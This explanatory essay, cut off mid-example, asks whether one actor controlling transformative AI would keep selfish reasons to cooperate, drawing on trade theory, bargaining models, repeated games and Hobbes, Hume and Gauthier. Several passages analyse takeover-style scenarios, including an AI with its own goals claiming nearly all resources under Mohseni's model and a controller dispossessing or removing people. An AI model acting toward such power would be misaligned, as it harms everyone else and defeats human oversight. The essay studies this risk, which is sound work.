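# Would a single actor in control of transformative AI still have reason to cooperate?

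## The argument and the terms it uses

People, companies and states cooperate for many reasons, and two of the most dependable are selfish: each side gains from what the other makes or does, and each has something to lose if the other resists. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that both reasons would disappear if one person, company or government controlled AI systems able to do everyone else's work and overcome everyone else's resistance, and that the party in control would then have no selfish motive for treating anyone else well.

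Even the richest company today depends on engineers who can resign, suppliers and customers who can go elsewhere, and a government that can fine it or shut it down. Suppose a company's AI systems do all of its research, run its mines, power stations and factories, build and repair the robots that work there, and protect all of this against thieves, hackers and armies. This company has replaced its engineers and suppliers. It doesn't need customers either, because its owners wanted money only to buy things that other people made, and their machines now make those things. If the government fines the company, nobody can collect the fine. The owners may go on paying bills and keeping promises, but it is hard to say what they would gain by doing so.

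A state could end up in the same position. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. A government whose AI systems did the work, produced the revenue and policed the streets would no longer depend on its citizens in this way.

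Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses", perhaps 50 million people, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. Amodei used the image to think about the risks of AI in general. The argument about cooperation adds the condition that the whole country takes orders from one owner.

### Terms

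Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This would include systems that took over most of the world's farming, manufacturing and research, but not a very good translation program. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, so copies of one system could draft a treaty, design a chip and find the fault in a power grid.

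AGI alone would not put the company in its imagined position, because a system confined to computers can design a factory but still needs people to build it. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a LessWrong forum post online by April 2023, describes developing AGI without robotics as one of the few ways to keep ordinary people necessary, since producing food, minerals and steel would still require human labor. Its author, who writes as dr_s, doubts that a society that could not stop itself from building AGI would refrain from developing robotics.

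The controller is the person, group, company or state that alone decides what the most capable AI systems do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which almost all the world's power ends up with a single country, a single company or even one person. A chief executive who must obey a court order is not a controller, and neither is any one of five companies with equally good systems. A large group can be a controller if its members act together in dealing with outsiders.

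AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. An AI is intent-aligned if it reliably does what its operator wants, whatever the operator's aims, so it would plan either famine relief or a blockade if told to. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that the first AGIs will probably be intent-aligned. People who run AGI projects like power, he writes, and they prefer their own values to the combined values of humanity. He also thinks it is easier to build a system that follows instructions than one that has good values of its own. If Herd is right, solving the technical problem would make AGIs carry out their operators' wishes without ensuring that those wishes are decent.

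A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overrule all others. A state would have one if it could disable every rival's missiles and data centres before anyone responded, even if it never did so. Nuclear weapons don't give a state this advantage while its rivals can still fire back.

Cooperation means keeping to an arrangement that also benefits the other side, even when one would gain by breaking it. Examples include delivering goods after receiving payment and respecting a border one could cross. Gifts don't count as cooperation. A controller who fed the whole world out of kindness would be treating people well without having any interest in cooperating with them. Kindness is a separate part of the argument.

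### The argument in numbered form

1. One actor gains decisive control over the most capable AI and keeps it.
2. Powerful actors cooperate with others mainly because they gain from them or fear them.
3. AI removes the controller's need for other people's work and support.
4. Other people can still do the controller some harm.
5. The controller's own motives, such as sympathy or conscience, do not fill the gap.

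Therefore the controller has no reason to cooperate with other people, and has some reason to restrict or remove them.

The second premise is an old idea about markets. Adam Smith remarked that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not to their benevolence. dr_s's post *The benevolence of the butcher*, which takes its title from that remark, argues that the owner of machines in an industrial economy needs workers, because machines multiply what a worker can do, perhaps a thousandfold, but produce nothing without one. The owner also gains if workers can read and can afford to buy things. AGI replaces workers instead of multiplying their effort, so its owner could grow rich while people in general were poor.

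Premise 1 could hold without premise 3, and vice versa. A conqueror with an unbeatable army had no need to fear the peasants, but he still needed them to grow grain. Ten self-sufficient companies of equal strength would need nothing from one another but would still have to reckon with one another's weapons. An actor loses both selfish reasons to cooperate only if both premises hold.

Premise 4 is more awkward than it looks, because the harm that people can do is also a reason to come to terms with them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a way to measure how much it can buy. The model concerns humans and an AI with goals of its own, who divide one unit of resources between them. Three of its quantities correspond to steps of the argument:

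- θ, the AI's independence, runs from 0 (the AI produces nothing unless humans receive enough to keep working) to 1 (it does not need them at all).
- γ is the cost of conflict to the AI, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.
- α is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare.

Premise 3 amounts to setting θ to 1, and premise 5 to setting α to 0. If talks fail, the AI then keeps everything except what it loses in the fight, so it will never concede a share larger than γ. Humans end up better off than they were before AI only if γ exceeds the share they need to live as well as they did then. Under the payoff function Mohseni uses for calculations, that share is one divided by the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. If productivity rises tenfold, humans need a tenth of the resources, and they can get more than that only if they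 can destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output.

If an AI merely does what it is told, Mohseni substitutes the people who control it for the AI in the model. α is then how much the controller cares about everyone else, and γ is how much damage everyone else could do to the controller's plans. If γ is above zero, the controller still has a reason to make some concessions, though these may leave other people poorer than if the AI had never existed. "No reason to cooperate" is therefore slightly too strong if we accept premise 4. The argument needs residual harm that is worth guarding against but too small to secure a decent settlement, or that the controller can eliminate with fewer resources than a settlement would take. Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI grows more capable, because the same damage makes up a smaller fraction of a larger output. The model assumes, but does not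 show, that people's power to do damage will not grow in step with output.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The last line of the argument combines two claims that people often treat as one. The weak conclusion is that cooperation is no longer in the controller's interest. The strong conclusion is that other people are only a risk to the controller, because they offer nothing worth having and might do damage.

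The weak conclusion can be true while the strong one is false, as in dr_s's own example, where 10,000 people own all the AGI and all the robots. They could trade what their machines produce among themselves and leave the rest of humanity to fend for itself. Outsiders would have no hold over them, because nobody would need the outsiders' labour and the robots would fire on any revolt without hesitation. But the example gives the 10,000 no motive to attack anyone. If the outsiders kept enough land and tools, they could farm and trade with each other much as before, poor by comparison but otherwise undisturbed. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing side, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. The point also applies to a human controller, since the power that makes other people useless to the controller may also make them harmless.

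The strong conclusion also requires showing that other people bring the controller no benefit at all, and that the remaining danger from them is worth the trouble of acting on. Even if other people are "only a risk", that does not settle what the controller would do about them. Watching people, disarming them and killing them are very different policies with different drawbacks, and a controller who feared a revolt might only watch them.

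A controller could also have reason to dispossess people who pose no threat. *agi and war*, another LessWrong post, responds to Garett Jones's observation that powerful states today mostly trade with weak ones and do not destroy them. The post argues that this is because people are now the most valuable thing a country has and are very hard to steal. The United States could occupy Mexico, but it would destroy much of what makes Mexico valuable and lose a trading partner. Once AGI has made labour cheap, most of the value lies in land, minerals and other property, which an invader can simply take. Outsiders could therefore farm in peace only if the controller had no use for their land.

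*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its analysis of risk. Concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will occur or that everyone else will permanently lose power. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The analysis includes cases in which the technology behaves just as its operators intend. The weak conclusion removes one motive for good treatment but does not explain how harm would follow, while the strong conclusion, or the property argument, supplies a motive for harm.

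### Who has made the argument

Herd gave one of the clearest early statements of this argument in the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (August 2024). A commenter was somewhat reassured that countries depend on one another and can retaliate. Herd agreed that cooperation has huge benefits in the modern world, but replied that "AGI will not need cooperation once it passes a certain level of capability." He argued that an AI that can improve itself and run factories that build more factories needs no allies, and that a human in charge of it would be tempted to use it, especially if whoever attacks first is likely to win.

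In the same comment, Herd added that such an AGI would still benefit from cooperation on the margin, but would depend on it far less than humans do. His statement therefore supports the claim that a controller would have much less reason to cooperate. The "no reason" in the numbered argument is a stronger claim. How much stronger depends on what other people could still offer someone who can make nearly everything, and on the drawbacks of dealing with them.

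The argument appeared before Herd in a post by dr_s, which is more than a year older and is about human owners from the start. The post discusses a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax capital and pay every citizen an income from the proceeds. It objects that citizens would then depend on the owners' benevolence, which it compares to relying on the butcher's benevolence for dinner. The objection is strong under premise 1, where no government can force the owners to do anything or the government itself is the owner. Without that premise it seems weaker, because governments collect taxes by force and don't depend on the owners' generosity. The idea is older still for AI with goals of its own, and Mohseni lists informal versions from 2015 onwards.

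Most of this discussion has taken place in forum posts and comment threads, with much less in journals. Formal treatments have begun to appear, but several leave out the most important case. For instance, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that humans and AIs could trade to mutual advantage if AIs had rights to make contracts and hold property. As Mohseni notes, they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction Rose Hadshar wrote for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the wider subject of a few people using AI to gain unchecked power. It ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world and is labelled "exploratory". In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar called the introduction "one of the only write-ups there is on this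 overall risk" and warned readers against taking it for a consensus view. She rated studies of AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" (the idea that powerful actors stop investing in people whose work they no longer need) as the best so far, though each covers only part of the subject.

That history affects how much confidence the argument deserves. People who make the argument tend to state its conclusion in a paragraph and leave the premises to the reader. dr_s has remarked that later, more popular posts outlined the same argument, so its frequency online is poor evidence that many people reached it independently. Much of the more careful work is about an AI pursuing its own goals. The reasoning about need and fear mostly still applies when a human takes the AI's place, but premise 5 becomes harder to defend, because a human controller grew up among other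 people and probably cares about some of them.

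## Why cooperation makes people better off

Premise 2 of the argument is that powerful actors cooperate partly because they gain from what other people do. There are several such gains, and an actor could lose interest in one but still want the others. Someone who no longer needed other people's labour might still want their inventions, or their help paying for a sea wall.

### Dividing up the work

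Adam Smith, in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), described a small workshop where ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith estimated that a man working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty a day. By his estimate, dividing the work multiplied each man's output at least 240 times.

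Smith gave three reasons for the increase. The first is that practice makes people faster. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make only two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had done no other work made over 2,300. Workers who stay at one task also save the time it takes to switch between tasks, and people who think about a single operation all day are likely to invent machines for it. Work is divided in the same way across a whole economy. Smith traced a labourer's coarse woollen coat back to shepherds, dyers and weavers, the sailors who fetched the dyes, and the miners and smiths needed to make the shears.

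The ten men didn't need different talents or independence from one another to get this gain. If one master had owned all ten as slaves, they might have made just as many pins. Specialisation requires many workers whose efforts fit together, so an actor with enough workers of its own can get the gain without dealing with outsiders.

### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

The reason to trade with someone who is worse at every task is less obvious. Suppose A can make either 12 units of food or 12 tools in an hour, while B can make either 1 unit of food or 3 tools. A is twelve times as productive as B at food and four times as productive at tools. Each works ten hours. A wants 30 tools and as much food as possible, and B wants only food.

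If they don't trade, A spends two and a half hours making the tools and the other seven and a half growing food, while B grows food all day. If they trade, A only grows food, and B spends all ten hours making tools and sells them to A for 15 units of food.

| | A has | B has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 90 food, 30 tools | 10 food | 100 food, 30 tools |
| With trade | 105 food, 30 tools | 15 food | 120 food, 30 tools |

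The same twenty hours of work now produce 20 more units of food and just as many tools. A gains 15 units because it gave B 15 for the tools, whereas making them itself would have meant giving up 30. B gains 5 because it received 15 units for a day's work that would otherwise have produced 10.

A and B gain from trading because A gives up one food for every tool it makes, while B gives up only a third of a food. B therefore has a comparative advantage in tools, even though A makes them faster. If B could make 3 food or 3 tools an hour, each would give up one food per tool and they would gain nothing by trading, even though B would be more productive than before. A must also be short of time, because it could make tools in idle hours without giving up any food. An extra 15 food would also matter little to a far more productive A.

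The idea comes from David Ricardo's *On Foreign Trade* (1817). In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine. Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at making both, but if the two countries swap the cloth for the wine, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90. John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, credited Ricardo with the first exact account of what countries gain from trade. Earlier writers had seen trade largely as an outlet for surplus produce.

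Ricardo also saw how the weaker party could lose its role in the trade. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if England's capital and workers moved to Portugal and made the cloth there. He expected most of them to stay at home, because owners distrust foreign governments and people dislike leaving their own country. England therefore exports cloth partly because its capital and workers don't move easily.

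The stronger party can lose its exports too, because what it can sell depends on the other side's production costs as much as on its own. Ricardo supposed that England found a better way of making wine. England would then stop buying Portuguese wine, even though nothing had changed in Portugal. On his figures, this would happen once England needed only about 89 men to make the wine. That is still more than Portugal's 80, but making a unit of wine would then mean giving up the same amount of cloth in both countries.

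### Ideas, shared risks and public goods

Other people's ideas can be useful even to someone who never trades work with them. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) bases a model of economic growth on how instructions for making things differ from other goods. Once someone has borne the cost of working out the instructions, people can use them repeatedly at no extra cost. Economists call such a good nonrival. The design of a disk drive is nonrival, but an engineer's skill is not, because the engineer can't be in two places at once.

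In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a disk drive and builds a factory to produce it. A second factory with as many workers doubles the output and needs no new design. If the firm also doubles the design hours, and the resulting drive holds 50% more, it produces three times as much storage from twice the inputs. A design also takes less engineering time per user as more people use it. If the firm makes 100,000 drives, the 10,000 hours come to six minutes per drive.

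In Romer's model, a larger market brings more research and faster growth. Size is measured by the stock of education and training, so a large population is not enough by itself. Other people are valuable as inventors and as customers who help pay for inventions. But inventors have less leverage than workers, because a design remains usable after its inventor dies or quarrels with its owner, while a factory stops when its workers leave. Unless inventors can keep their methods secret or get a court to enforce a patent, they can withhold only their future ideas.

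People can also gain by sharing risks, even if they produce no more than before. Suppose 1,000 households each have a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 sacks of grain in a given year. If they agree to share all losses equally, each household loses 10 sacks on average, and between 9 and 11 in most years. Most people would prefer this to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 sacks, because the last sacks a household loses are the ones it needs most.

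Kenneth Arrow set out the general principle in a 1963 article on medical care. An insurer that covers many people whose risks are independent bears very little risk, so the security it provides is a net gain to society. The gain is smaller if many people suffer losses together, as in an epidemic. A drought that ruined all 1,000 households would leave none able to help another. Someone who owned 1,000 farms in different climates could spread the risk without any neighbours.

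Public goods give people another reason to act together. Paul Samuelson defined them in 1954 as goods that everyone enjoys in common, so that one person's use "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Murray Rothbard quotes this definition in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* to criticise it. James Buchanan explains in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that in the pure case one unit serves the whole community and extra users add no cost, though he considers this definition very restrictive.

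Suppose a sea wall costs 600 and saves each of 100 households 10 in flood damage. No household would build it alone, but if each pays 6, each is better off by 4. But a household that refuses to pay is protected as well as the others, so everyone has a reason to pretend not to mind floods. A government can solve this problem by taxing everyone. A landowner who stood to lose more than 600 would have reason to build the wall alone, and the neighbours would then get it free.

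### Creating a surplus and dividing it

The 20 extra food in the trade between A and B is the surplus, which is what the two gain together by trading. B would accept anything above 10 food for the tools, and A would give anything below 30. The surplus is 20 at every price in that range, including the earlier price of 15, and the price only determines how it is divided. At 11 food A gets nearly all of it, and at 29 B does.

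People often confuse the two questions when they discuss trade between countries. Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah who criticise the textbook case for free trade, cite a 2012 survey of prominent economists in which none disagreed that free trade brings long-run gains larger than any losses. That claim is about the total, so some people can still lose. If another toolmaker had been supplying A before B came along, that toolmaker has lost a customer and does not benefit from the surplus of 20 unless somebody passes on a part of it.

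Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two people would divide a surplus if both were rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He laid down some conditions that the answer should meet:

- The two never settle for an agreement if another one would be better for both.
- If they lose some options that they would not have chosen anyway, their choice stays the same.
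- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- The units in which we measure each person's satisfaction make no difference.

The only division that meets all of these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains, counting each person's gain from what they would have if the talks failed.

To prove this, we choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No other available agreement can have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would then give a product above 1. We then add imaginary options until the two positions are interchangeable, while keeping every total at 2 or below. In this larger set, the two people must choose a gain of 1 each. By the second condition, their choice stays the same when we remove the imaginary options.

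If each extra unit of food is worth the same to A and B, and neither can trade with anyone else, an equal split gives a product of 10 × 10 = 100, while a split of 15 and 5 gives only 75. Under Nash's solution, A would therefore trade 20 food for the tools.

If another toolmaker offers A 30 tools for 18 food, A can gain 12 without B, so only 8 of the surplus of 20 depends on a deal between A and B. They split the 8 equally. A ends up with 12 + 4 = 16, B gets 4, and the price falls to 14 food. If instead B has the alternative, a buyer willing to pay 22 food, then B gets 16, A gets 4, and the price rises to 26. In general, if A could gain *a* elsewhere and B could gain *b*, A's share is (20 + *a* − *b*) ÷ 2, provided that *a* and *b* add up to less than 20. A better outside option brings a larger share of the surplus without changing its size. But if the other toolmaker were willing to sell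 for 10 food, A could gain the full 20 without B, and the two would have nothing to bargain over.

Poverty also weakens a bargainer, because a poor bargainer has more to lose from walking away with nothing. Suppose B is so hungry that the first few extra meals matter far more than later ones, and B's satisfaction rises only with the square root of the extra food. The product of their gains in satisfaction is then largest when B gets about 6.7 and A gets 13.3, even if neither has anyone else to trade with.

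Solutions other than Nash's can also be defended. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique division, though not the same one as Nash's. In the simple case of A and B, both solutions give the same result, because any rule that wastes nothing, measures gains from the outside options and treats identically placed people alike will split whatever is left equally. A more serious limitation is that Nash assumed in 1950 that neither person could affect the other without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which people can make threats.

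Suppose A could destroy the 10 food that B would grow alone, at a cost to A of 2, and B believes A would do it if the talks failed. Compared with working separately, failure would now leave A at −2 and B at −10. An agreement worth 20 is therefore 32 better than failure, and each gets half of that gain. A ends up with −2 + 16 = 14 and B with −10 + 16 = 6. Without the threat, each would have had 10, so A has taken 4 food from B without producing or destroying anything. The cost of conflict, γ, enters Mohseni's model in the same way. The result depends on whether people believe the threat and on what makes them keep the agreement afterwards.

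### Why a monopolist still needs customers

A monopolist has great power over prices but still depends on trade. Suppose buyers will take Q units of a good at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. If many sellers compete, they drive the price down to 20 and sell 80 units. Some buyers would have paid nearly 100, and in total buyers pay ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200 less than they would have been willing to pay.

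A single seller can choose the price. Its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is largest when it sells 40 units.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Seller's profit | 0 | 1,600 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 |
| Total surplus | 3,200 | 2,400 |

The monopolist takes 1,600 from the buyers and costs them another 800 that nobody gets. The 800 is the value, above cost, of the 40 units it doesn't make, for which people would have paid between 20 and 60 each. If the monopolist could charge each buyer the most they would pay, it would sell all 80 units and keep the whole surplus of 3,200. None of the surplus would be lost, but the buyers would be no better off than if the good didn't exist.

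Even so, buyers limit what an ordinary monopolist can do. If it raised the price from 60 to 70, it would sell only 30 units and its profit would fall to 1,500. Arrow notes that at a monopolist's most profitable price, a 1 per cent price rise always loses it more than 1 per cent of its sales (about 1.5 per cent in this example). American doctors charged rich patients more than poor ones, and Arrow used this point to dispute the claim that they did so to maximize profit. Patients were almost certainly less sensitive to price than that, which implies that the doctors could have earned more by charging more. Some doctors also treated the poorest patients for free, which Arrow took as a sign that social and ethical considerations mattered as well.

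A monopolist also needs customers who can pay. Suppose its customers become poorer and will pay 40 less for every unit, so that P = 60 − Q. The monopolist now does best by selling 20 units at a price of 40, and its profit drops from 1,600 to 400. If the customers lose everything, it earns nothing. It may overcharge them and keep competitors out, but unlike the self-sufficient company imagined earlier, it has a selfish reason not to ruin its customers.

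## What makes a stronger party cooperate

A and B both gained from trading food for tools, but only because both delivered. If B hands over the tools first, A can keep both the tools and the food. If B expects this, B will grow food instead, and neither will gain anything.

Some joint plans don't have this weakness. Two friends who have agreed to meet at a concert have no reason to break the plan, even if they argued about which concert to choose. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out, nobody has to enforce such an agreement, because breaking it hurts both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

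### Keeping a promise for the sake of the next deal

Imagine a strong party and a weak party who deal with each other once a year. Each can keep to their arrangement or cheat. The strong party's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Weak party cooperates | Weak party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Strong party cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Strong party cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two parties deal only once, the strong party does better by cheating. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the weak party cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the weak party cheats. The weak party faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

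If they expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely, cheating has a later cost. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. How much the later cost matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a party values next year's payoff relative to this year's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

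3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. δ must therefore be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so each party has to value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

This depends on a long future and a harsh punishment. If the weak party retaliates for only one year and then forgives, the stronger party gains 2 by cheating now and loses 2 next year, so the retaliation won't deter it if it discounts the future at all. Two years of retaliation work only if δ is at least about 0.62. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 that sees an even chance of the relationship ending before next year will act as if its discount factor were 0.45, and cheat. A high enough δ makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two parties who each expect the other to cheat every year have no reason to stop.

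If the strong party gets *v* each year after a breakdown instead of 1, and nothing else changes, its condition becomes δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − *v*). At *v* = 2.9, the threshold is about 0.95. The strong party now loses only 0.1 a year after a breakdown, so it would take twenty years of losses to cancel a gain of 2, even without discounting. At *v* = 3 it loses nothing, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The strong party is just as patient as before, and the weak party still loses 2 a year after a breakdown.

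This is the formal basis for the claim that AI could remove the incentive to cooperate. AI could raise *v* by producing what the weak party used to supply, or by protecting the strong party from retaliation by the weak party.

But the calculation holds the terms of the deal fixed, and the weak party might accept worse terms. Suppose that *v* is 3 and the weak party pays the strong party two-thirds of a unit at the end of each year in which both have cooperated. The strong party then gets 3.67 a year from cooperating and the weak party gets 2.33. Both now have a threshold of 0.67, so cooperation is possible again. The last column of the table shows the lowest discount factor at which cooperation is possible if the weak party makes the payment that best sustains it.

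| Strong party's yearly payoff after a breakdown | Discount factor needed on the old terms | Discount factor needed on new terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 3 | None below 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | None below 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | None below 1 | None below 1 |

At *v* = 5, the two parties together get 6 a year whether they cooperate or not, so the weak party has nothing to offer. Below that point, a better outside option gives the strong party a larger share, as in Nash's bargaining problem, and makes the deal more fragile without necessarily ending it. The argument about AI therefore holds only if other people have nothing to offer that is worth the controller's restraint, which is a stronger condition than the controller being able to manage quite well alone.

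All of this assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings cannot make them cooperate, however much they care about the future, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. If only one of them has a gun, the other can't even threaten a gunfight, so if cooperation breaks down, the armed one gets whatever life is worth to him with the other gone.

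### Hobbes and Hume on unequal strength

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued for peace on the grounds that nobody is strong enough to be safe. People differ in strength, he wrote, but the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

At first, this equality makes people enemies. If two people want something that only one can have, each has some hope of winning. Each also knows that the other might attack, so it is sensible to overpower others until nobody left is dangerous. When everybody does this, there is no farming, building or trade, and people live in constant fear of a violent death. Hobbes thought that three passions lead them out of this condition: the fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life, and the hope of earning one by work. Each person gives up the right to do as they please if others do the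 same. Fear and the prospect of gain both motivate cooperation here, as in the argument about AI.

Hobbes did not expect people to keep such a bargain without enforcement, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". According to *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, agreements become valid only when there is a government strong enough to make people keep them. Hobbes also answered a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he would benefit, arguing that nobody can survive alone and that allies will take in a known promise-breaker only by mistake. The reasoning is the same as in a repeated game. It gives an ordinary cheat a good reason to keep promises, but not someone who can survive without allies.

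In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people set up governments by consent because none of them could win power over all the rest by force. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule and defend everyone "according to his own discretion". Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule and did not think that any human being had such power. The first premise of the argument about AI is that somebody could acquire it. Surveillance might uncover secret plots against that person, and an alliance of the weak could do little against an army of machines. Still, Hobbes's irresistible man defends the people he rules, and not needing their consent does not give him a reason to destroy them.

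A century later, David Hume separated need from fear more sharply. He held that justice, by which he mainly meant respecting property and keeping promises, exists because it is useful. He tested this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. In one, we live among creatures who are rational but so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. Hume concluded that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would own things only as long as we allowed it. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's paragraph controversial and connects it with the idea that justice depends on a rough equality of power.

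Hume also imagined that each human being could survive and have offspring without anyone else's help. He thought such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. A controller who satisfied every premise of the argument would have no reason to fear anyone, just as we would have no reason to fear the weak creatures, and would need no one, like the solitary being.

The weak creatures might be quite useful to us, but that would not help them, because they could not refuse us. *Hume on Resentment* notes that they can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status, but that they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights. People whose work a controller still wanted could be in the same position if the controller could force them to do it. Even then, a ruler may have selfish reasons to tax subjects lightly instead of taking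 everything.

Hume's example gives little reason to rely on a stronger party's gentleness. He wrote that Europeans were so much stronger than the Indians of America that they were tempted to imagine themselves among creatures too weak to resist, and that they threw off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity". They were wrong about the people they were dealing with, but believing that nobody could hold them to account was enough to make them abandon those restraints.

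### Gauthier and the people left out

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern attempt to base morality on mutual advantage. Gauthier asked which limits on their own behaviour rational people would accept if they took no interest in one another's welfare. He answered that they would accept limits that leave each of them better off than without cooperation.

Gauthier argued that the prisoner's dilemma can be solved without retaliation, because it pays to become the sort of person who keeps fair agreements with others of the same sort, even when cheating would bring more on a particular occasion. People can often tell who is trustworthy and leave the others out of their deals, so a cheat misses many chances to cooperate. That is a serious loss to someone who needs partners, but it would matter little to a controller who didn't. Gauthier acknowledged that when people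 are unequal, one of them may gain most by coercing another, and that his theory then gives that person no reason to hold back.

He did argue that coercion makes a poor basis for an agreement. In one of his stories, masters consider freeing their slaves and having them provide the same services by consent, which would save the expense of guards and whips. But once free, the slaves have no reason to keep terms they accepted only because of the whips, so the masters must offer better terms if they want willing service. A controller served by machines does not have to choose between coercing people and offering them better terms.

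The standard objection to theories that base morality on mutual advantage is that they leave out anyone who can neither help nor hurt the rest of us. Infants will grow up, but some people have disabilities so severe that they will never contribute to anyone's material advantage. Most of us think these people have a right to decent treatment and should not have to depend on kindness. Animals and future generations raise the same difficulty. Critics conclude that mutual advantage cannot be the foundation of morality.

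Contractarians, who base morality on agreement, have several replies. Some accept the result and say, with Hume, that we owe the powerless humane treatment but not justice. Others bring the powerless in through people who do have bargaining power, such as parents who will refuse to join an arrangement that leaves their children unprotected. Protecting the weak can also serve as insurance, since an accident could disable anyone. John Rawls, who belongs to a different branch of the tradition, asked what principles people would choose if they did not know how strong, talented or rich they were. They would want to protect the weak, but the reason for complying would no longer be that the strong gain by it.

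This dispute is about what the strong owe the weak, while the argument about AI is about what the strong stand to gain. Gauthier's critics can agree that a controller would have no selfish reason to spare the powerless and still say it has a duty to spare them. The replies don't supply a selfish reason either. Parents have no leverage over someone who needs nobody's agreement, and a controller who is certain of staying in power doesn't need insurance. The insurance reply is much stronger before anyone has won, when any government or company might end up powerless and all of them would have reason to agree that the winner must respect the others. But the winner would have to keep this agreement after the reason for making it had gone.

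### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

A company about to build AI that would make it the controller might promise to share the proceeds and keep obeying the law. Both it and everyone else might prefer this to a fight. But by the time the company has to keep the promise, nobody will be able to punish it for breaking it, and the others already know this. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it.

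Fearon used a simple model to show how this can lead rational states into war. Two states divide something worth 1 every year. One of them is getting stronger. If they fight this year, the rising state wins with probability *p*₁, and from next year on it would win with the higher probability *p*₂. Whoever wins takes everything from then on. War costs the declining state *c*, and both states have discount factor δ. The declining state will attack this year if

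δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a prize worth 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 90 per cent chance from next year, and a war costs each side 0.5. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 and the rising state 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5. If they agreed to give the declining state 60 per cent of the prize and the rising state 40 per cent forever, they would get 6 and 4, so both prefer the agreement to fighting now.

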